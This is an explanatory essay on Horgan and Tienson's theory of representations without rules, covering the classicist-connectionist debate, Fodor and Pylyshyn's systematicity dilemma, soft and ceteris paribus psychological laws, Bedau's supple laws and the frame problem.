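# Horgan and Tienson on Representations without Rules and Soft Cognitive Laws

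## What did Horgan and Tienson claim, and against whom?

Representations without rules is a theory of thinking that the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, then colleagues at Memphis State University, developed from 1988 on. According to the theory, people think in structured representations, which are mental states made of parts, as sentences are made of words. The meaning of a representation depends on its parts and how they combine. But no set of exact rules that a programmer could write down determines how a thinker gets from one representation to the next. Horgan and Tienson held that thought does have regularities, but that they are "soft", with exceptions nobody could list in full.

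Horgan and Tienson's combination of structured representations with doubts about rules was unusual in the cognitive science of the 1980s, when the two ideas belonged mostly to different schools.

### The mind as a program

The dominant school was classical cognitive science, or classicism, which takes the mind to be something like a digital computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the classicist view as one in which the mind stores information as strings of symbols and produces new strings in sequence by following a program's instructions.

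Such a program operates on symbols by their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a rule that takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and produces the sentence p. Given "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", a machine running this rule produces "Fred likes broccoli". The machine needs no information about vegetables, only a way of detecting "and" between two sentences. The output still makes sense because p is true whenever "p and q" is true. Classicists hope to explain reasoning in general with rules that operate only on the form of symbols but produce results that make sense given what the symbols mean.

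The rule about "and" is a representation-level rule, an exact rule stated in terms of what a system represents. In *Rules*, Horgan and Tienson (2008) characterize classicism as the view that cognitive processes consist of steps from one representational state to the next, governed by such rules.

### What a connectionist network is

Connectionism, the rival school, models the mind with artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units loosely based on nerve cells. The approach goes back to the 1940s and became prominent again in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes of models of memory, language and perception.

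Each unit has an activation, a number that often lies between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is a product:

influence of *i* on *u* = activation of *i* × weight of the connection from *i* to *u*

An active unit (activation 1) with a connection of weight 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the receiving unit, which adds up all such contributions and passes the sum through an activation function. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, the function is a step with its threshold at 0.65, so a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and 0.2 leaves it off. A rule like this, which determines a unit's activity exactly from its inputs, is a node-level rule. Nobody in this debate doubts that networks obey such rules.

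The weights come from training. Take a network whose 100 input units stand for features of animals ("has hooves", "swims") and whose 100 output units stand for kinds of animal. If every input connects to every output, there are 10,000 weights, far too many to set by hand. The modeller starts with random weights, presents the features of a donkey, and compares the output with the right answer. A learning rule then adjusts each weight. In the version that connectionists call the delta rule, the adjustment is:

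change of weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the input unit

Suppose the donkey unit should reach 1 but reaches only 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. Every connection from a fully active input grows by 0.06, so the network will give a slightly better answer for the next donkey. The 1986 revival depended on backpropagation, which extends the method to networks with "hidden" units between input and output by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error.

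After enough rounds the network sorts animals correctly, although no one has given it a definition of a donkey. Its learning is stored across the weights. At a given moment, it often represents something by a pattern of activation over many units rather than by any single unit. NETtalk, a 1987 network trained to pronounce English text, came to distinguish vowels from consonants through two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units.

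An early result shows why this looked like a threat to classicism. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. It mastered 460 verbs, mostly regular, in about 200 rounds of training, and did fairly well on verbs outside its training set. Midway through training it made errors such as "broked", which children also make. A single mechanism, with no rule "add -ed" written into it, produced the regular pattern and many of the exceptions. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the model did badly on some new regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks associate instances and fail to master general rules.

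### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known classicist response to connectionism was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper first corrects a misunderstanding about the dispute. Connectionists and classicists both believe in mental representations, but they disagree about how representational states are organized and what processes operate on them. Showing that nerve cells form a network does not settle this disagreement, because a network of cells could be running a classical program.

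Their main argument starts from what they call systematicity. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others related to it in content. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Structured representations explain this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and whoever can assemble one has what is needed to assemble the other. If a network instead had a separate, unstructured state for each whole thought, it could have one state without the other, but we do not find people with minds like that.

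A connectionist therefore faces a dilemma. If her network lacks structured representations, it doesn't explain the systematicity of thought. If it has them, it is a classical machine at the level that matters to psychology, and a description of its units and weights shows only how the brain runs the program. Nobody disputes that networks can implement classical programs in this way. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to wire three neuron-like units so that the third computes "and", becoming active only when the other two both are.

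The dilemma has force only if accepting structured representations requires accepting the rest of classicism. But classicism claims both that thoughts have structure and that exact rules operate on that structure. Systematicity is evidence for the structure, but it takes a further argument to establish the rules. Horgan and Tienson set out to use this gap.

### Three ways to respond

Some connectionists accept the dilemma and settle for its second option. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls them implementational connectionists. They hold that the mind is a neural network and also, under a more abstract description, a symbol processor, and that connectionist research should find out how the network gives rise to the symbol processing.

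Radical connectionists give up structured symbols altogether. They regard symbol processing as a bad guess about the mind, and they point out that their networks cope with noisy input, adjust to context, and lose accuracy gradually instead of crashing when units fail, all of which classical programs do badly. Horgan (1997), in *Connectionism and the philosophical foundations of cognitive science*, describes a popular reading of connectionism that he and Tienson call "non-sentential computationalism", on which the mind computes, but not over anything like sentences.

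Horgan and Tienson responded by keeping the structure and dropping the rules. In the abstract of the 1991 reprint of *Settling into a New Paradigm*, their first paper on the subject, they called this position a "neglected region in the logical space of views about cognition".

| Response | Does thought use structured representations? | Do exact rules operate on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the dilemma (implementational connectionists) | Yes | Yes, and the network carries out the program |
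| Give up structured representations (radical connectionists) | No | No, since there are no structured symbols to operate on |
| Keep the structure, drop the rules (Horgan and Tienson) | Yes | No, soft laws take their place |

Real models do not always fit one row. Researchers have built hybrids that store symbolic information in activation patterns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that whether a brain contains symbol processing may turn out to be a matter of degree. Some positions are also close to the third row but differ from it on the main point. For example, Smolensky, a leading connectionist theorist, holds that lower-level computation satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that this can amount to a higher-level competence that hard rules characterize, even though actual behaviour strays from it. Horgan and Tienson deny that there are hard rules at the higher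 level.

### The three tenets

The clearest compact statement of the view comes from a critic. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, distils it into three tenets, which in slightly plainer words are these:

1. Cognitive systems have representations with syntactic and semantic structure, and the laws of cognition are sensitive to that structure and to the content of the representations.
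2. No quasi-exceptionless, tractable laws at the level of representations govern mental processing.
3. Soft, tractable laws at the level of representations do govern it.

The first tenet restates the language of thought hypothesis, the idea that simple mental symbols combine into complex ones much as words combine into sentences. Horgan and Tienson meant it to be uncontroversial, and here they side with Fodor and Pylyshyn against the radical connectionists.

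The second tenet's denial is aimed at classicism, but the terms "quasi-exceptionless" and "tractable" limit what it rules out. A quasi-exceptionless law fails only when something from a lower level or from outside interferes, as when a thinker has a stroke. Classicists never claimed that psychological laws were stricter than this, since physical damage can stop any computer from following its program. A soft law can also fail for psychological reasons, such as a competing desire. "Tractable" means fit for a program. In a 1988 passage that Aizawa quotes, Horgan and Tienson required the rules to be general enough, systematic enough, and interrelated "in such a way that they could constitute a program". A list that merely pairs every possible input with an output would not count. They conceded that the idea was hard to state exactly.

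The third tenet makes the theory less sweeping than the phrase "without rules" suggests, because it allows for psychological laws. Horgan and Tienson expected psychology to find true generalizations about how people think, but not ones that a programmer could use to reproduce the thinking.

### What counts as having a rule

Whether a mind or a network "has rules" depends on what counts as having a rule, and Horgan and Tienson's claim is easy to mistake for a weaker one.

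A system can store a rule as data, or the rule can be built into the system. A new cashier may sort coins by consulting a card that says which coin goes in which tray. A mechanical sorter needs no card, because the coins roll down a slope past holes of increasing size and each drops through the first hole wide enough for it. The rule is built into the widths of the holes, and nothing in the machine represents it. Aizawa's example is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. The marks may stand for numbers, such as one stroke for one and two strokes for two, but the instructions the machine follows do not appear on the tape.

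Horgan and Tienson claimed more than the obvious point that a neural network contains no list of written rules. They took classicism to assume that some program, whether stored or hardwired, governs thought, and they most clearly denied the importance of the hardwired kind. Aizawa says it is less clear how far they also meant to deny stored rules. The three tenets don't seem to require that denial. People do recite recipes and rules of grammar to themselves, and a soft law could govern how they then use them.

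A rule can describe a system's behaviour without governing it. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above one half, because that is her policy and she checks. Her flatmate Ben never looks at a forecast, but takes his umbrella whenever hers is missing from the stand. The sentence "takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above one half" is true of them both, but the rule governs only Anna, because it is part of what causes her behaviour but not his. Similarly, saying that a computer keeps track of the company payroll describes what it does without specifying the mechanism inside.

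Horgan and Tienson denied both that exact representation-level rules govern cognition and that such rules describe it. In a 1988 sentence that Aizawa quotes, they wanted a model that was "not to contain or be describable by such rules". The second denial is bolder, because a rule that governs a system also describes it, but a rule can describe a system perfectly without playing any part in how it works. A critic could refute the second denial with one accurate set of exact, program-like rules for human thought, even if the brain worked quite differently. Aizawa instead attacks the first. His syntactic argument is meant to show that the exact rules for a network's units, together with an interpretation of its activation patterns, yield exact representation-level rules that govern the network. If he is right, those rules also describe the network, so both denials are false.

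### From 1988 to the book

Horgan and Tienson first presented the view in *Settling into a New Paradigm* (1988), published in a supplement to the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*, as a response to a "Kuhnian crisis" in cognitive science. The historian Thomas Kuhn used "crisis" for a period in which an established framework accumulates problems it cannot solve. They thought connectionism was an attractive way out, but that their view deserved consideration whatever became of connectionism. They knew of no network at the time that fitted the view, because they judged that existing networks did not use structured representations at all. They placed their hopes in tensor products, Smolensky's technique for encoding structure in patterns of activation.

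"Representation without Rules" followed in 1989 and "Soft Laws" in 1990. By 1989 Horgan and Tienson were more confident of Smolensky's technique, and wrote that connectionism shows one way in which representations without rules might be realized. Horgan told Aizawa in correspondence that the "might" expressed uncertainty, though a reader could take the sentence to mean that connectionism had already realized them. In 1992, four years after proposing the theory, Horgan and Tienson wrote that it was still an open question whether any connectionist system could have the features their view requires.

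In 1991 Horgan and Tienson reprinted their first paper alongside rival views in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a collection they edited. It appears in the part on whether cognition requires syntactically structured representations, next to a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn by the philosopher Andy Clark. The next part covers whether connectionism can supply such representations. There Smolensky argues for his technique, and Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argue that it fails.

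Horgan and Tienson gave the full statement of their view in 1996, in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology*. They kept the language of thought and the soft laws, and put new emphasis on the mathematics of dynamical systems, which treats a system's changing state as a path through a space of possible states. On their account, many "cognitive forces" act on a thinker's symbols at once. The physical forces in a network sustain these cognitive forces but are not identical to them. Horgan called the position "dynamical cognition" in his 1997 survey.

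## What makes a psychological law soft?

Horgan and Tienson's standard example of a psychological law is that if someone wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, she will go to the refrigerator. The law explains many such trips, but it has exceptions. Whether it is soft depends on where the exceptions come from and whether anyone could list them all.

### Three kinds of law

Suppose Maria wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, but never gets there because she has a stroke or is hit by a falling 747. Such exceptions come from below psychology or from outside it. As Aizawa points out, a creature with a human psychology but a different anatomy might never have strokes and might survive the jet. We therefore learn nothing from Maria's failure about how wants and beliefs lead to action.

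But Maria may also stay in her chair because she is on a diet, or doesn't want to miss the conversation, or would rather not drink in front of the people she is with, or suspects someone has wired a bomb to the refrigerator. In these cases her brain is working properly, and another of her beliefs or desires explains why she stays.

Philosophers often put both sorts of exception on one list. Rupert (2007), in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*, states a similar law about wants and beliefs whose exceptions include distraction and "a severe brain hemorrhage", and remarks that no one can say precisely where the list ends. Horgan and Tienson separate the two sorts because only the first can defeat a quasi-exceptionless law, while either can defeat a soft one. They contrast both kinds of law with exceptionless laws, which hold whenever their stated conditions hold.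 One example, if it is true, is Newton's law of gravitation, by which any two bodies with masses *m₁* and *m₂* at a distance *r* attract each other with a force of *Gm₁m₂/r²*, where *G* is a constant.

Classicists know that the beer law, as it stands, can fail for psychological reasons. They expect research to add conditions such as "and she is not dieting" and "and she does not suspect a bomb" until only non-psychological events, such as a stroke or a falling jet, can make it fail. Horgan and Tienson reply that there are infinitely many psychological exceptions, so the list of conditions could never be completed.

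Some ways of completing the law are too trivial to count. Adding "and nothing else stops her" completes it but identifies no exceptions. Describing Maria's entire state of mind might also complete it, but the resulting law would apply to almost nobody else, and a collection of such laws would be a mere list of inputs and outputs, which Horgan and Tienson do not consider a program. Aizawa notes that softness and tractability (fitness for a program) are logically independent. A law could have no psychological exceptions and still be too unwieldy to program. So Horgan and Tienson could be wrong that psychological laws are soft but right that no program captures them.

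### From basketball to thinking in general

Horgan and Tienson argued from cases, and discussed at length the case of a professional basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot. His choice can depend on how fast he is running and how well he is shooting and passing that day. It can also depend on where his four teammates are, how fast they are moving, and how well each is catching, passing and shooting. Other relevant factors include the positions, speeds and defensive weaknesses of the five opponents, the positions of the referees, the time remaining and the tempo of the game. Horgan and Tienson suggested that most human decisions are like this, and that nobody could list all the relevant considerations, even in principle.

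The example shows that a decision made in under a second can be sensitive to many things at once. It also makes the usual picture of a few beliefs and desires producing an action look too simple. But it doesn't show that the list of relevant factors is endless. The positions and velocities of ten players on a flat court come to only 40 numbers, and a programmer could add the clock, the score and each player's recent form. A large number of variables doesn't rule out exact laws either. A weather model applies exact equations to millions of measurements.

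The inference also needs the premise that there is no limit to the *kinds* of things that could matter. The player may pass because a teammate's parents are in the crowd, or shoot because he has just heard that the club plans to sell him. Almost anything he believes could affect his choice, given suitable other beliefs. This premise is plausible, but the basketball list doesn't establish it. The main support for it is the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance which of the many things a thinker knows will be relevant.

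Aizawa describes Horgan and Tienson's reasoning as "merely a different extrapolation" from the usual one. Traditional psychologists see exceptions leading to better generalizations and expect this to continue, while Horgan and Tienson expect each new generalization to meet new exceptions, as earlier ones have. A series of examples cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides predict that the list of exceptions will be unfinished at any given time.

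Horgan and Tienson also extrapolated from deliberate choices to "virtually all of human cognition", and simpler behaviour may not fit. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, considers a newborn who wants milk and searches for the breast. In her view this law can fail only for physical reasons, because the baby has no competing desires, such as keeping to a diet or impressing company. She was arguing against the philosopher Mott, who had assumed that for any psychological law, some further mental state can override it. She admits that instincts are a difficult case because it is unclear whether a newborn's "wanting" is the same kind of state as an adult's. If it is, at least one psychological law is quasi-exceptionless, and softness is a feature of minds with enough beliefs and desires to conflict with one another.

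### Softness is not randomness

A law can leave an outcome open without being soft. Radioactive decay follows a probabilistic law, which allows several outcomes and gives an exact probability for each. An atom of uranium-238 has a one-half chance of decaying within about 4.5 billion years and the same chance of lasting longer, so neither outcome is an exception to the law. For this reason Aizawa counts the law as exceptionless.

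Random output alone does not make the laws of a mind or machine soft. Suppose that wanting a beer gave Maria exactly a 70% chance of going to the refrigerator, whatever else she wanted or believed, so long as she stayed healthy. Nobody could predict what she would do on a given evening, but the law would be quasi-exceptionless, and a programmer could reproduce it with a random number generator.

Softness doesn't require chance either. Even if each total state of Maria's mind led to exactly one next state, every manageable generalization about people who want beer might still have psychological exceptions that no one could list.

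A law about the probability of a behaviour can also be soft. Suppose that, over hundreds of games, a player passes to a certain teammate 70% of the time from a certain position. That figure is an average over games in which he had different things on his mind. He may be less likely to pass when he is angry with the teammate and more likely when he wants to make up with him. The law about his chances of passing is soft if nobody could complete the list of such influences.

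### Are soft laws empty?

A *ceteris paribus* law holds only if other things are equal, which is what the Latin means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) sets out a dilemma for such laws. Without the hedge, "birds can fly" is false, because penguins and birds with broken wings can't. With the hedge, it seems to mean "birds can fly, except when they can't", which is trivially true. One solution is to replace the hedge with a list of exceptions, but Horgan and Tienson hold that no such list is possible for psychological laws.

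In 1991 the philosopher Stephen Schiffer and Jerry Fodor debated in the journal *Mind* whether psychological laws can be true at all. Fodor thought that a lower-level science could supply what the hedge leaves out. Wanting a beer has many possible realizers, which are the physical states that constitute it in one brain or another. A realizer does not guarantee a walk to the refrigerator, but it may do so together with some further physical condition, which Fodor called a completer. As Fischer Servi reconstructs the exchange, Schiffer tried out this definition on Fodor's behalf:

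"Other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if every realizer R of A has a completer C such that R and C together guarantee B.

Schiffer then argued that psychological laws would fail the test. If a mental state can exist in very different physical forms, one of those forms may have no completer for B. The law would then be false, even if it worked for every other form. He concluded that talk about beliefs and desires is useful but does not state true laws.

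Fodor answered by relaxing the definition. A law can still hold when a realizer has no completer for it, provided that realizer has completers for many other laws about the same mental state. If it lacked completers for most of them, it would not be a realizer of that state, because a state of wanting beer is whatever plays the role of wanting beer. Mott found a flaw in the relaxed version. It makes the "law" that thirsty people, other things being equal, eat salt come out true even if no realizer of thirst has a completer for eating salt, because all of them have completers for many other laws about thirst. One repair, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to require that enough realizers have completers for the law in question. Fischer Servi judges that both Schiffer's and Fodor's positions survive the later criticism largely intact.

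Fodor's answer fits soft laws only in part. He expected psychology to be unable to explain most exceptions to its laws, but it can explain exceptions caused by diets, though not those caused by strokes. Horgan and Tienson could still borrow his idea. For the brain of each person who wants a beer, there may be a physical condition that holds only when neither a stroke nor a diet interferes. The beer law could then be true even though no psychologist could ever list all its exceptions.

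Even a true law is inadequate if nobody could test it, and *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith 2002) treats this as the decisive problem. "Other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" does not imply that a given F is a G, or even that it is probably a G, because other things may not be equal. A tester could assume that they are equal. If she can check that assumption, she can replace the hedge with it and get a strict law. Otherwise, she has not genuinely tested the law.

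Explaining the exceptions to a hedged generalization does not show that it is a law. Many white substances are safe to eat, and a chemist can give a well-supported explanation of why each white poison is dangerous, but this is no evidence for a law that white substances are safe, other things being equal. Earman and colleagues suggest that hedged statements are shorthand for a body of precise findings. An oncologist who asserts that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, is referring to findings such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers. These findings are testable, and there is no additional hedged law for them to support.

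Defenders reply that a hedge can have definite content without a list of exceptions. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, says the hedge limits the claim to cases where nothing interferes with a particular mechanism, whether or not anyone can say what might interfere. Lange (2013) holds that hedged generalizations count as laws of a science if they stay reliable under the suppositions that matter for its purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Lange's example of an empty hedge, in which someone claims she can run a four-minute mile and adds a new condition after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Her listeners soon realize that she has committed herself to nothing. Hedges in a working science differ because people trained in the field largely agree on what counts as interference before they know the result.

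The beer law passes this test fairly well. Most people recognize that the arrival of Maria's disapproving mother-in-law gives her a reason to stay in her chair, and that its being Tuesday does not. Researchers could ask judges to read descriptions of many such evenings and say whether anything would keep the person from getting up, and only then check what each person did. This weakens the argument about testing, since judges can decide case by case whether other things are equal without a general formula. Earman and colleagues could answer that the study tests a precise statistical claim about judges' verdicts. That is fair, but judges who kept predicting correctly in unfamiliar situations would have some grasp of a real pattern, which could reasonably be called the beer law.

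If the objection succeeds, Horgan and Tienson would have to give up the claim that soft laws govern thought, but they could still hold that no programmable, quasi-exceptionless laws govern it. Earman and colleagues themselves accept that sciences such as psychology have not stated strict laws.

### Are the laws of physics soft too?

Horgan and Tienson held that the laws of everyday psychology differ in kind from basic physical laws. According to Guarini's *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000), they made two claims. The first is that the two kinds of law differ in logical form, because physical laws lack the kind of "other things being equal" clause that psychological laws have. The second is that psychological laws are about the actual world, whereas physical laws, when physicists apply them, are best understood as being about an idealized one. Guarini argues that they made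 a persuasive case for neither claim. He had already reached this conclusion about the clause in his dissertation, *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998).

Defenders of psychology and economics often welcome the comparison with physics. Keil's *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie* discusses the view that these sciences are "no worse off than physics" because physical laws need hedges too. The comparison is a problem for Horgan and Tienson. Astronomers write programs that predict the orbits of planets, even if the laws they use are hedged. If psychological laws were hedged in the same way, the hedges would be no reason to think that a program could not capture thought.

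The best defence of the first difference comes, surprisingly, from Earman and colleagues, who argue that only the applications of fundamental physical laws have hedges, and that physicists can state those hedges exactly. For example, the rule that a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature fails if someone hammers on the end of the bar or a rigid casing holds it in, and the list of exceptions seems to go on. But a physicist can replace the whole list with one condition, that no external stresses act on the bar's surface. Similarly, a planet moves in an ellipse if and only if its sun's gravity is the only force on it. When other forces act, Newton's theory determines how small they must be for an astronomer to ignore them.

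Psychology could try to do the same by adding the condition "and she has no stronger competing desire", which covers the diet, the conversation and the bomb. However, an engineer can measure the stress on a bar without first seeing whether it expands, and physics has an exact rule for adding forces together. Psychologists have no comparable way to measure the strength of every desire before seeing what a person does, and no exact rule for how a diet, good manners and thirst combine. If they found both, a quasi-exceptionless law would replace the beer law. Horgan and Tienson's contrast with physics therefore depends on the claim that psychologists never will, and they need more than the form of the laws to support that claim.

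The second difference is harder to defend. Physicists idealize when they calculate a fall without air resistance, but people who study human behaviour idealize too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that political economy treats people as solely occupied in acquiring and consuming wealth, although no economist was ever so absurd as to think they really are. The beer law can be read as a similar idealization, describing a person with only one desire.

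### Exceptions in classical AI

In *Dynamic Systems and Paradise Regained*, an editorial on Horgan and Tienson's 1996 book, the philosopher Eric Dietrich objects that nobody holds the view they reject. He writes that he doesn't know a single classical cognitive scientist who thinks that "exceptionless rule-governed symbol manipulation" explains any part of cognition. He points to the subfield of classical research on defeasible reasoning, in which a reasoner draws provisional conclusions and withdraws them on learning more. A program of this kind concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and withdraws that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. Dietrich adds that soft laws resemble the heuristic rules, or rules of thumb, in expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge as a large set of if-then rules.

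His description of the target is inaccurate, since Horgan and Tienson attributed quasi-exceptionless rules to classicism. More importantly, although the rule "birds fly" has exceptions, the Tweety program applies it and withdraws the conclusion according to a second rule, which has no exceptions short of a hardware fault. A system that handles exceptions by exact instructions is therefore still classical in Horgan and Tienson's sense. A rule of thumb in an expert system, or one that researchers find in a language model, is soft only if no exact rule governs its use.

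Dietrich is right, however, that a programmer can easily write a rule that gives way to a competing consideration, so the fact that diets and bombs defeat the beer law is no evidence against classicism. The dispute depends on whether exact instructions could cover *all* such cases. Horgan and Tienson wrote that human thought is too subtle and sophisticated to conform to programmable rules, and Dietrich asks, "How on earth could they know this?" He also calls their notion of competing cognitive forces "a thin metaphor", which is a fair complaint as long as nobody can say how the forces combine.

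The record of expert systems somewhat supports Horgan and Tienson. Bedau writes in *Supple Laws in Psychology and Biology* that these systems sometimes work well in narrow domains but are brittle outside them, and that adding more knowledge leads to a combinatorial explosion. If 20 considerations can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, over a million, and ten more considerations raise the number to over a billion. But this is a problem for programs that store a separate response for each combination. A program that calculated how considerations weigh against each other would not need to store these responses, so the failure of expert systems is weak evidence about programs in general.

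### Bedau's supple laws

Horgan and Tienson say that psychological laws have too many exceptions to list, but they don't say what the exceptions have in common. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed an answer, dividing the exceptions into two groups. In a *rule-breaking* exception, a person fails to do what is most sensible given everything she believes and wants, perhaps through confusion or weakness of will. In a *rule-proving* exception, she departs from the rule because something else is more sensible in her situation. Bedau calls a law "supple" if it has rule-proving exceptions.

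| Why Maria doesn't fetch the beer | Level of the exception | Is it the sensible thing to do? |
|---|---|---|
| She has a stroke | Below psychology | No |
| She gets confused and walks into the wrong room | Psychological | No (rule-breaking) |
| She is keeping to her diet | Psychological | Yes (rule-proving) |

The idea also applies to reasoning. People who believe P, and believe that P implies Q, usually infer Q. But someone with good reason to doubt Q may instead give up P, or question whether P implies Q. She breaks the rule to keep her beliefs accurate, which is what following it is normally good for.

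A supple law describes the usual result of a deeper regularity, which is that people do or believe what is most reasonable given their other desires and beliefs. In unusual circumstances, the same regularity produces the exceptions that prove the rule. Bedau adds that there may be no algorithm for finding the reasonable response in an arbitrary situation, and that sometimes trial and error is the only way to find it.

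A common purpose helps answer the charge of emptiness because it explains why a diet belongs on the list of exceptions and the day of the week does not, and why people can recognize exceptions they have never met. It does not make the law exact, and Bedau concedes that a phrase like "whatever is most reasonable" does not specify when to expect an exception. A common purpose also leaves out Maria's walk into the wrong room, a psychological exception that serves no purpose of hers. Suppleness covers only the exceptions that are a mark of intelligence, so it is narrower than softness, which covers both kinds.

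Bedau tried to explain supple laws using artificial life, the study of lifelike processes through computer simulation. In its models, exact rules determine how each simulated organism behaves and reproduces. Over many generations the population shows patterns that no one wrote into the program, such as a tendency for useful innovations to spread, and these patterns have exceptions that depend on context. The low-level rules and the starting conditions determine everything that happens, but in general the only way to predict a pattern with certainty is to run the simulation. On this account, supple laws at one level can result from a program at a lower level. Bedau had no such model of a mind, and argued by analogy from the biological models.

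## Why think that no program could capture how people reason?

If there is no limit to the kinds of things that can matter to a decision, a program for thought needs a general way to work out which ones do. Horgan and Tienson argue that no program could have one, and their main evidence is the frame problem. This problem began as a technical difficulty in artificial intelligence (AI), and philosophers turned it into a general puzzle about relevance.

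### From robots to relevance

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. If a robot paints a box red, a rule about painting gives the box's new colour. But the program can't conclude that the box is still in the same place, or that the door is still shut, unless the programmer adds statements saying so. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, the programmer could need close to 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Researchers have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

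The wider puzzle is how a thinker finds the facts that matter among everything she knows. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates it with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this information but failed to work out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of a plan before acting. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stays outside the room working through thousands of them so that it can ignore them.

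Fodor argued that even the technical solution depends on a prior judgment of relevance. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. As Seager explains, plugging in the refrigerator then changes every particle in the universe, so the assumption that most things stay the same fails badly. A program avoids this because its programmer has left fridgeons out of its vocabulary. Hayes answered that philosophers had missed the point, since AI researchers were looking for a notation, not for what to write in it. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it does not solve the wider puzzle.

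### Fodor's two features of belief formation

Suppose Ruth has told Omar that she will meet him for dinner in Chicago tomorrow, and he is deciding whether to book a table. He hears that there will be no wind. This would not matter if Ruth were driving, but she is sailing across Lake Michigan, so he begins to doubt that she will arrive. Her boat has an engine, which reassures him. Then he remembers a neighbour's complaint that the fuel pump at Ruth's marina is broken, and he worries again until he recalls that she filled the tank on Sunday. He books the table. This reasoning takes him a few seconds, but nobody writing a restaurant-booking program would have thought to include a rule about marina fuel pumps.

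The case shows both features that Fodor attributed to belief formation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called it "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else she is trying to find out. He also called it "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on her whole system of beliefs. The broken pump counts against Ruth's arrival for dinner only given the calm weather, the boat and an empty tank, and how much it counts depends on how far Omar trusts the forecast and his neighbour.

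These features make an exhaustive search hopeless. If Omar had only 10,000 beliefs, a program could quickly check all 50 million pairs. But the pump matters only in combination with several other facts. There are about 167 billion sets of three beliefs, over 400 trillion sets of four, and even more sets of five. The program needs a way to go more or less directly to the few combinations that matter.

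Fodor thought that computation could explain specialized processes that draw on a limited stock of information, such as parsing a sentence, but he doubted that it could explain general belief formation. *Holism Without Tears* quotes his "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", that "the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it". The paper describes his pessimism as surprising because he was usually among the more optimistic defenders of cognitive science.

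### Horgan and Tienson's argument

Fodor thought the problem might prevent cognitive science from explaining general reasoning. Horgan and Tienson thought that no theory based on rules could explain it, but that a different kind of theory might.

Horgan and Tienson state their conclusion in terms of the cognitive transition function, which maps each total cognitive state to the state or states that can follow it. A total cognitive state includes everything the person believes, wants and perceives at a given moment. They adapt a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the function a system computes, the algorithm by which it computes it, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. Horgan and Tienson replace "algorithm" with the broader notion of a mathematical design. A mind could then have a definite transition function without using a program that operates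 on its representations to get from one state to the next.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything a person believes may prove relevant to any question she considers. (Empirical in part. Cases like the fuel pump support it, but "anything" is an extrapolation from them.)
2. How strongly evidence supports a belief depends on the whole body of what she believes. (Empirical as a claim about how people reason, though philosophers also defend it as a claim about how they should.)
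3. People nevertheless form beliefs well enough and quickly enough to manage in an open-ended world. (Empirical.)
4. Classical programs have not managed this outside narrow domains, despite decades of work. (Empirical, and a judgment about the field up to the mid-1990s.)
5. The programs failed because they used representation-level rules, and not because researchers had yet to find the right rules. (Extrapolation.)
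6. So no programmable set of representation-level rules could do what people do. (Extrapolation. It is only as secure as step 5.)
7. So the human cognitive transition function is not tractably computable by representation-level rules. (Follows from 3 and 6.)

"Tractably" again excludes a bare list of states and their successors.

Horgan and Tienson give a shorter version of the argument in a later paper, *Cognition needs syntax but not rules* (2006), where they argue that the richness of human thought supports both claims in the title. Evolution could not equip people in advance with representations of every place they might live, so people need a systematic way to produce new representations of indefinitely many places, and Horgan and Tienson see no way of doing this without syntax. They also argue that no exceptionless rules can describe how a person thinks, because there is no limit to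 the factors she might take into account.

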